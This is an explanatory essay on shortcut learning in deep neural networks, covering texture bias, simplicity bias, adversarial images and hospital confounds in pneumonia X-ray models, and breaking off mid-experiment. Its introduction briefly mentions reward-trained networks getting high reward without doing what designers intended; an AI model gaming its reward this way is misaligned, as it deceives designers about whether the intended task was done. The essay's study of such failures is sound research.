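# Generalisation and Shortcuts in Deep Neural Networks, Compared with Human Learning

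## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A deep neural network is a computer program that computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers. These numbers are set by a training procedure that works through examples, rather than by a programmer. Such networks can recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and beat world-class players at Go. But a network can also match or beat people on a test and then surprise its designers by doing badly on a slightly different version. Researchers disagree about what such failures mean. The network may have learned the rule its designers intended and failed because of something incidental, or it may have learned an easier rule that happened to work on the first test.

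Critics who compare networks with human learners make four complaints. Networks need far more data or practice than people do to reach the same level of skill. They fail when conditions change in ways that people handle easily. Nobody can interpret the solutions they learn, so nobody can predict where those solutions will fail. And when networks learn from rewards, they find ways to get a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted.

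### How a network learns

A network that sorts photographs into cows and camels receives each photograph as a list of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights (the adjustable numbers), adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for each animal, such as 0.9 for cow and 0.1 for camel. Before training, the weights are random, so the probabilities are useless.

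A loss function turns the quality of an answer into a single number. The most common one for this kind of task is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In base 2, the loss is 0.07 bits if that probability is 0.95 and 4.3 bits if it is 0.05, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The computer repeats this many times, usually on small random batches of examples, and the labels are the only part of the procedure that refers to cows.

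Low loss on the training photographs proves little, because a stored list of the answers would achieve it too. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled photographs to test generalisation, which means performing well on examples that played no part in training. But they usually split one collection at random, so the training and test photographs share its peculiarities. If the whole collection comes from the same few farms, the test photographs do too. A distribution shift occurs when the data a system is used on differ in kind from its training data, and a test drawn from the original collection cannot show how the system will perform after such a shift.

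### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort the rules that a network might learn into nested sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on similar test data. The rest have overfitted, meaning they depend on accidents of the particular training examples. Some of the rules that pass the test also keep working when conditions change in ways that the designers' intended solution would survive. Rules that pass the test but fail under those changes are shortcuts.

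"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network that learned to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new drawings with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the first test, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

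The cow and camel example, with invented figures, shows why training does not determine which rule a network learns. Suppose the training set holds 100 cow photographs, 95 taken on grass and five on sand, and 100 camel photographs, 95 on sand and five on grass. The table gives the share of correct answers for different rules. The last column is for photographs in which every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass.

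| Rule | Training photographs | New photographs of the same kind | Backgrounds exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the animal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Judge by the background | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Judge by the background, with the ten exceptions memorised | 100% | 95% | 0% |

The animal rule and the background rule with memorised exceptions can both bring the training loss to zero, so the loss does not favour gradient descent ending at either one. Earlier in training, the network is even less likely to move towards the animal rule, because once it has picked up the background, 190 of the 200 photographs already have a low loss and only ten still push the weights towards the animal. The two rules' scores on the held-out test differ by five percentage points, but in practice some cows stand far off or half behind a fence, so a network that judged by the animal might also score 95%. If all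 the cows had stood on grass and all the camels on sand, the rules would differ only in the last column.

Real networks behave much like this. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. People also use the background, and recognise an object faster in its usual setting, but their accuracy drops much less when that setting is missing.

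*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists two alternatives to defining a shortcut by how it behaves under a shift. One defines it as a cue with no causal link to the label, and the other as a cue that small deliberate changes to the input destroy. The behavioural definition has the advantage that an experiment can show whether it applies, but the experimenter must decide which rule was intended and which changes are fair. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend choosing shifted tests on which most current models struggle. This is a sensible way to find faults, but scores on tests chosen for their difficulty are a poor guide to how often networks fail in ordinary use.

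### Networks that can memorise and still generalise

A large network can lower its loss by memorising its training examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured how much such networks can memorise. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a frog might be labelled "truck" and no pattern connected pictures with labels. A network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on this training set but scored 9.78% on the test photographs, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the true labels and the same training procedure, it again reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test. A larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

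These results undercut the classical explanation of why learning works. Statistical learning theory guarantees that training errors will be a good guide to errors on new data of the same kind if the learner chooses from a limited set of rules. If a learner that is too inflexible to fit noise fits the data, it has probably found a real pattern. A network that fits pure noise is not limited in this way. The standard techniques for restraining a network do not explain why it generalises either, since the test score rose only from 85.75% to 89.05% when Zhang and colleagues turned two of them on. The theory is still correct, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out, but its guarantees do not apply to these networks, which generalise without them.

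Something other than a lack of room to memorise must therefore steer training towards weights that also work on new data. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs one, because the data alone never determine a single rule. A network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, its training data, the loss and the details of gradient descent, and much of it is unplanned. The most popular proposal is that this bias favours simple rules. For linear models, the most basic kind, mathematicians can prove something close to this, namely that gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest weights overall among all those that fit perfectly. For deep networks, support for the proposal comes from extensions of such results and from experiments.

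The classical theorems connect the flexibility of a whole set of rules with success on new data. The new proposal is about the simplicity of the one rule that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. The simplicity of a single rule also depends on the language in which it is written. In the stars and moons example, a fully connected network has separate weights for every position in the image, so "top right or bottom left" is an easy rule for it. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have kept it from learning the shortcut. Calling a rule simple therefore predicts little unless one also says which network it is simple for, and whether the simple rule in the data is the right one.

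### How a taste for simple rules produces shortcuts

Where the simple rule is the wrong one, the same bias works against the designers. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the trade-off as a problem of message length. Imagine sending all the labels in a training set to someone who already has the photographs. The cheapest way is to send a rule, followed by whatever is needed to correct its mistakes:

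total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label to correct it

Here N is the number of examples. Their hypothesis is that a network ends up near the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and the animal rule takes 1,000 (these figures are also invented). The background rule is right 95% of the time, so it needs an average of 0.29 bits of correction per label, while the animal rule needs none. With 200 photographs, the background rule takes about 157 bits in total, far fewer than the animal rule's 1,000. The totals are equal at about 3,100 photographs, and beyond that the animal rule has the smaller total. If 99% of cows stood on grass and 99% of camels on sand, the totals would not be equal until about 11,000 photographs.

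More data can thus stop a network from relying on a shortcut, and so can more examples where the shortcut fails, such as pictures of cows on beaches. But more data can also make a network generalise worse, because with enough examples it becomes worthwhile to learn complicated cues that reveal where a picture came from. These cues improve the score on the original mix of sources but fail on a new one. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits that carried an easy misleading cue (colour) and a hard one (small watermark patterns), and found that networks moved from cue to cue as the message-length calculation predicts. Something similar happens within a single training run. When Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits, it learned colour quickly and relied mainly on the digit only later.

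In these toy tasks, the researchers planted the cues. Nobody can list every cue in a large collection of real photographs or measure how many bits each would take to describe. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that size alone helps much, since large collections also have systematic biases. The formula is consistent with that doubt, because if the exceptions never appear in the data, the background rule never needs correcting, however many photographs are added.

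### Performance and competence

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have at best crude colour vision. The rats were in fact telling the paints apart by smell, not sight, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper published in The Gradient the same year, places the experiment in a laboratory at the University of Oxford. The story comes from a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. Students who learn a chapter by rote take a similar shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues cite educational research in which this approach improved scores on typical multiple-choice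 exams.

The rat experimenters had measured performance, what a learner scores on a test, and had taken it for competence, the general ability the test is supposed to measure. This distinction, which comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, applies to failures as much as to successes. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. Yet in a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They have the knowledge but lack the motor control to show it. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

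Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in one direction only, doubting their successes but taking their failures at face value. In one of their examples, people had beaten language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, added a few worked examples to the models' input, the models did as well as the people or better.

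Researchers disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, an old maxim of animal psychology, and advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. Millière and Rathkopf worry about the habit of dismissing any ability that works in an unfamiliar way. They judge competence by how general the method is. A method that works for any sum counts as competence at addition, even if no person would add that way, but a giant table of memorised sums does not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a single pass or failure does not settle whether a system has a capacity. Both camps need much the same experiment, one that changes the conditions to separate the shortcut from the ability and removes obstacles unrelated to either.

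### What people mean by understanding

Arguments about competence tend to become arguments about whether a network "understands" anything, and people mean different things by that word. Some require only that the network succeed when conditions change. Others require an internal model that reflects the structure of the domain and yields the right answers. Still others require an explanation in terms a person would accept. A learner can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

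The philosopher David Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, builds his account around the internal model. On his definition, a system understands some property of a domain if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the domain.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links connect the parts of the model with the things they stand for.
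- The system itself can use the model to work out the answer.

The last condition requires more than a successful probe. A probe is a small separate model that researchers often train to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. Freeborn treats a successful probe as evidence that the information is there, but not as proof that the network can use it.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions allowed short-term prediction and little else. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Newton derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and Gauss explained the square by the fact that a field spreading evenly through three-dimensional space weakens at that rate. Each step derived more of the facts from a deeper model. Freeborn suggests two rough measures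 of understanding: how far the system has compressed the regularities of the domain, and how wide a range of irrelevant changes leaves its predictions accurate. A shortcut also compresses the training data, but it relies on a coincidence in the sample that doesn't hold elsewhere.

He does not think understanding requires an explanation in words. A physicist catching a ball has a working model of its flight but does not solve Newton's equations. Anyone who says a network lacks understanding because it cannot explain itself should be ready to say the same of someone catching a ball. An explicit theory still has advantages, since other people can inspect it, criticise it and build on it, and he thinks networks fall short here. He calls their condition "fractured understanding", by which he means that they often track real regularities, but in many locally reliable pieces that use variables different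 from the natural ones and have few general principles connecting them. He treats language models separately because whether a model understands language and whether it thereby understands the world are different questions.

The account is deliberately minimal, and sceptics can reasonably ask for more. In particular, it does not require an understanding of causes. A network could meet all four conditions by predicting well from what it observes, yet wrongly predict what would happen if somebody intervened. Freeborn treats causal understanding as a further, richer kind of understanding and does not develop it.

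## Recognising objects in photographs

In the cow and camel example, the misleading cue was in the background, but competing cues can also be part of the object itself. In an ordinary photograph, either a cat's outline or its fur is usually enough to identify it. Most research on which of these cues networks use starts from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The best networks label new ImageNet photographs about as accurately as people do. But outline and fur go together in those photographs, so a network's accuracy cannot show which one it relies on.

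### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the cues of outline and surface by making pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another. They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and repaints it with the surface patterns of a second. Their best-known picture has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

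The full set contained 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories, including bear, bottle and truck. The researchers made them from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, using only photographs that all four networks in the test had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise that limited further processing in the brain. They then had a second and a half to click one of 16 icons. The experimenters told them there was no right or wrong answer.

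The score, called shape bias, is a simple ratio:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A shape answer matches the object that supplied the image's outline, and a texture answer matches the one that supplied its surface. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, ignoring all others. For images with a cat's outline and an elephant's texture, a network that answers "elephant" 60 times, "cat" 20 times and something else 20 times has a shape bias of 20/80, or 25%.

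| Who or what gave the answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The same networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on drawings that kept only the edges. That result is harder to interpret, because the networks had trained on photographs and silhouettes don't look like photographs. The networks might have failed because of this distribution shift, regardless of how much they relied on shape. Geirhos and colleagues gave more weight to the mixed pictures because these look more natural.

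*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes a similar test with 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network VGG-19 ranked the label matching the outline first for only five of them, and 209th on average. The outline counted for more than the surface for artefacts and other rigid objects, but the surface counted for more for animals.

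One reason for these results is that a network can do well on ImageNet without recognising whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that cannot combine information across more than a small patch of the picture. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, and one limited to 33 × 33 pixels did so for 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Texture is also easier to detect than shape. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte points out that far more pixels carry information about texture than lie on an object's boundary, and that a network's first layers already detect local features.

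### Retraining on restyled photographs

If the training photographs cause the bias towards texture, training on different images should remove it. Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Texture then no longer predicted the label, but the objects' outlines mostly remained. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs.

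The next table shows how often the correct label was among the network's top five answers.

| Training photographs | Tested on ordinary photographs | Tested on restyled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Restyled | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The rule that ResNet-50 learned from ordinary photographs is a shortcut, as defined earlier, because it fails after a change that does not stop people from recognising the objects. The rule it learned from restyled photographs works on both kinds, but is less accurate than the first rule on ordinary ones. Training on both kinds and then briefly on ordinary photographs alone removed this loss of accuracy. The resulting network's top-ranked label was correct for 76.7% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the original network, and it was better at locating objects within a scene.

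Training only on restyled photographs also made the network more resistant to most distortions, including noise and changes of contrast, although it had not been trained on any of them. The exception was blur. This does not prove that the network had learned to use shape as people do, because restyling the surfaces may have made it robust in some other way.

### What the test measures

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise both the pictures and the procedure. Style transfer copies more than texture, so a boat painted with "chair texture" contains recognisable bits of chair. It also paints the background, so the texture fills much more of the picture than the outline does. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged anyone in doubt towards the shape answer.

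Their own method weakens one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measures how much of the original accuracy remains. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes such as a wheel or an ear. To weaken texture, they used a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges. The twenty participants chose from written names this time, and the networks received the same photographs.

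An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after the smoothing and 83% after the 3 × 3 shuffle, but only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. People kept 76% after the 6 × 6 shuffle, the condition that hurt them most. Newer training methods closed much of this gap. A ResNet-50 trained with them kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%.

These figures are strong evidence that older networks depended on small, distinctive parts of objects, but weaker evidence against a texture bias. By the researchers' own measurements, a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in place. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which may disturb a network more than a person. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count any evenly repeating pattern as texture, even a picture full of bottles, while Burgert and colleagues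 would count the neck of each bottle as local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that identifies objects from small pieces and depends little on how the pieces are arranged.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with the formula for shape bias itself. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture right in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a network that gets them right in 80% and 20%. The second makes far more use of both cues, but the ratio does not reflect this. A network's shape bias can also rise simply because it has become worse at recognising textures.

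The test also counts only some of the labels a network can give. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but only "cat" is on the list of permitted answers, its answer is recorded as "cat". Kim and colleagues measured how much this matters for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. With the restricted list, the networks named the shape in 20% of the mixed pictures and the texture in 30%, on average. With the full list, the figures were 4% and 21%. With these averages, the formula gives a shape bias of 40% for the restricted list and 16% for the full list.

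People also had trouble with the pictures. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures separately and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, so some of the human preference for shape may come from textures that people could not make out. Kim and colleagues propose a replacement set of 6,000 pictures in 20 categories, ten that people know mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they know mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Agreement on these pictures was much higher, at 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The proposed method also scores each cue separately, based on how high the correct label ranks in the network's full list.

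### The same pieces in a different order

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) directly measured how good networks are at recognising shape, which a ratio of shape to texture cannot show. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another. The same pieces might make a wolf and, after shuffling, an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a network can tell them apart only by the arrangement. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds for one pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

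Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The best came close to human scores, and the worst showed almost no sensitivity to arrangement. A network's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to how well it did on the anagrams. They compared two versions of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, divide a picture into small squares and combine information from any of them, however far apart. The version trained on labelled photographs scored 76.35% on ImageNet and 23.61% on the anagrams. SigLIP, the version trained to match pictures with text, scored 74.96% on ImageNet and 77.78% on the anagrams.

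To find out how a network solves the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues altered another transformer, DINOv2, which had learned from pictures without labels. The anagram score fell sharply when they let each square in a middle layer use information only from squares one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they let it use only more distant squares. DINOv2 therefore combines distant parts of the picture. The BagNets, which cannot do this, scored near chance, so the networks with high scores were not relying only on clues at the seams between pieces.

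The anagram results also change how the earlier retraining result should be interpreted. Training on restyled photographs greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can apparently rely less on texture and more on local edges and parts without becoming much better at recognising how those parts fit together. Across all the networks, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in anagram scores.

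### Silhouettes and broken outlines

Another large comparison with people gave less favourable results. A team led by Biyu He at New York University, with Mugihiko Kato as first author, published it in iScience on 17 September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the team compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes. Others showed a texture such as fur without an outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner details but destroyed the overall shape.

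No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was left. Some of their mistakes were strange by human standards, and Spektrum's *Maschinelles Sehen* mentions altered pictures that networks took for crossword puzzles.

The difference from the anagram results may come from the pictures. Unlike the anagrams, a black silhouette has no shading or inner detail, and it is a large distribution shift for a network that learned from photographs. A silhouette is also only part of what people mean by shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that inner contours, shading and shadows also convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints. To include those cues, the researchers made 120,000 pictures of three-dimensional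 objects with substituted textures.

Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents the iScience result as a structural limit that more data will not remove, but also reports the researchers' leading hypothesis that the cause is training on large passive collections of images, which could be changed. An experiment with broken outlines also suggests that the amount of data matters. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested how well 50 people and 1,038 networks recognised everyday objects, such as bananas and shovels, in highly fragmented black-and-white pictures. The group's longer paper on this work, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), reports that most networks scored barely above chance, but that those trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance.

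People do not see five billion labelled photographs, so if scale is one way to get there, it is not the human way.

### Starting with a newborn's eyesight

Infants' vision is at first blurred and weak in contrast and colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this poor start helps a learner recognise objects by shape. They used decades of measurements on people to work out how sharpness and sensitivity to contrast and colour change between birth and the age of 25. They then degraded a network's training pictures to match, starting with a newborn's view and improving it as training went on. All the test pictures were sharp.

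The main experiment used a ResNet-50 and 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. When trained only on sharp pictures, the network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the developmental schedule raised the shape bias to 70% and the accuracy to 65.0%. A second version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and a third, which Lu and colleagues had chosen to favour shape, reached 90%. Adults score about 96% on this test of shape bias, and children aged four to six score about 88%.

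Contrast mattered more than blur, which earlier work had mostly focused on. A schedule that changed only the contrast produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for one that changed only the sharpness. The order also mattered, since the shape bias was lower when the researchers used the same range of degraded pictures but shuffled the ages.

These scores have the same weaknesses as the mixed pictures and their formula. Lu and colleagues also chose their schedules partly by how much shape bias each produced, so the 90% is to some extent a result of optimising for the test. Better evidence of a real gain comes from a different test, which uses 6,874 pictures of natural scenes whose elements are arranged to form a hidden shape that people can pick out easily. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of them, and one trained on restyled photographs in 14.3%. The version trained with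 the shape-favouring schedule reached 36.2%, about four times the ordinary network's score, but still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes.

On the same pictures, multimodal models, which take both text and images as input, did worse than this much smaller network. ChatGPT-4o named 15.2% of the hidden shapes, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout 12.5%, even though they were prompted to look for a shape. People were using much newer versions by late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Learning from text and pictures together seems to help with some kinds of shape but not others. Networks trained this way had some of the best anagram scores, and when Burgert and colleagues removed cues one at a time, these networks came closest to people. But CLIP, an earlier network of the same type, named only 15 to 17% of the hidden shapes.

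The developmental schedule raised shape bias in all nine architectures that Lu and colleagues tried, and the two versions of the ViT-B/16 scored very differently on the anagrams. Architecture alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the difference between networks and people. Some designs, such as BagNets, prevent a network from using overall shape, but among designs that allow it, the training data and objective make a large difference.

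### Learning new categories

All of these tests compare people and networks after they have finished learning. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, compared them during learning. They taught people and networks the same new categories, and tried to equalise the starting point, the pictures available and the feedback after each answer. Throughout the training, they tested both on unseen pictures.

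The networks needed about as much data as people, contrary to the common complaint that they need far more. But a network's accuracy on the training pictures rose before its accuracy on new ones, a delay that Huber and colleagues call a generalisation lag. People could classify new pictures as soon as they could classify the training pictures.

The lag suggests that networks first learn details specific to the training pictures and only later learn features that carry over to new ones, whereas people use such features from the start. But an adult in the experiment has been looking at objects for decades, and a network with an equal starting point has already trained on many other photographs. The result therefore concerns adding categories to a visual system that already works. It doesn't show how much experience either learner needs to build such a system, which is where the complaint about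 data is strongest.

### Changes too small to see

Unlike the silhouettes and the mixed pictures, an adversarial image looks normal to a person, but it still makes a network give the wrong label. Under the usual definition, an attacker may change each pixel value by at most a set amount, ε, and the changed image is adversarial if the network's label flips. To find one, the attacker uses the gradient method used in training, but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

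Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change that people cannot see, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Their explanation is that many tiny effects add up. Suppose a network's score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Raising every value with a positive weight by ε, and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε, increases the score by

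ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the w's are the weights and n is the number of pixel values. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights are all of the same size, this change moves the score about 388 times (the square root of n) as far as a typical change of the same size with random signs, because the random effects mostly cancel. Ordinary noise is therefore a poor test for this weakness.

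The arithmetic shows how small changes can have large effects, but not why training produces weights that respond to patterns people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these patterns really do predict the label. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs from the random-label experiment described earlier, and went as follows:

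1. They trained a network on the ordinary photographs with their true labels.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and computed a small change that made the network give that class. A photograph of a dog might get a change that made the network label it "cat".
3. They relabelled the photograph with the new class. The picture still looked like a dog, but its label was now "cat".
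4. They trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled photographs alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, and someone who learned from it by eye would do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. The new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained in the ordinary way. Only about one photograph in ten had kept its true label, by chance, yet the network could often recognise a real cat. The small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

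In a stricter version, the researchers always chose the next class in the list as the new class, so all the photographs of one class received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would get almost every test photograph wrong, but the new network still classified 43.7% of them correctly.

A network can lower its loss by using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. A network that uses invisible patterns is therefore doing what it was trained to do, and these patterns help it classify new photographs of the same kind. They still count as shortcuts, because a change far too small to affect the intended rule can reverse them. The experiment also explains why an image that fools one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same patterns.

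Not every adversarial image works this way. In a 2019 reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real photographs. Some of the weakness therefore comes from predictive patterns, and some seems to come from faults in what the network has learned.

Changes designed to fool neural networks can also mislead people who see a picture only briefly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed changes that fooled a group of networks and then showed the altered pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. People had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog, and the changes made them choose wrongly more often. As a control, the researchers turned the change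 upside down before adding it to the picture. This degraded the picture by the same amount but reduced people's accuracy less, so the specific pattern mattered.

Such short viewing times might have made people unusually easy to mislead. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph, say of a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. One version had been altered to make networks label it "cat", and the other had been altered towards a different class. People picked the "cat" version more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The effect was small, and it appeared only because people had to choose between two pictures that both still looked like a vase. Human vision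 responds to some of the patterns that networks use, but gives them far less weight.

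## Reading chest X-rays in a new hospital

A network that screens chest X-rays is usually used in hospitals that supplied none of its training images, so it faces a distribution shift. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured the resulting loss of accuracy. They collected 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network on pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new patients from those two hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

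They measured the network's performance by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

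The network did worse in Indiana. More surprisingly, it did much better on X-rays from the two hospitals it was trained on when they were pooled than on those from either hospital alone. This was because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

### Two hospitals and two disease rates

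In an invented example, hospital A X-rays 100 patients, 30 of whom have pneumonia, and hospital B X-rays 100, two of whom have it. A rule that ignores the lungs and uses only the hospital gives everyone at A a high score and everyone at B a low one.

Pairing each of the 32 patients who have pneumonia with each of the 168 who don't gives 5,376 pairs. The rule ranks 2,940 correctly (pneumonia at A, none at B) and 140 wrongly. The other 2,296 are ties, which each count as half, so the AUC is (2,940 + 1,148) / 5,376, or 0.76. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

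Information about the hospital also helps a network that does use the appearance of the lungs. Suppose a faint shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At A, the shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from 30:70 to 120:70, a probability of 63%. At B, it raises them from 2:98 to 8:98, or about 8%. Giving different answers at the two hospitals lowers the training loss, and a sensible doctor would do the same. Now suppose a third hospital's images look like A's, perhaps because it uses the same model of scanner, but its patients have pneumonia as rarely as B's. The network would output 63% there, when the correct probability is about 8%.

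All this requires the network to recognise the hospital, which proved easy. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the source of each X-ray, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the token wasn't necessary, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

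To check that networks exploit this, they built five training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%, but with the cases divided differently between the hospitals.

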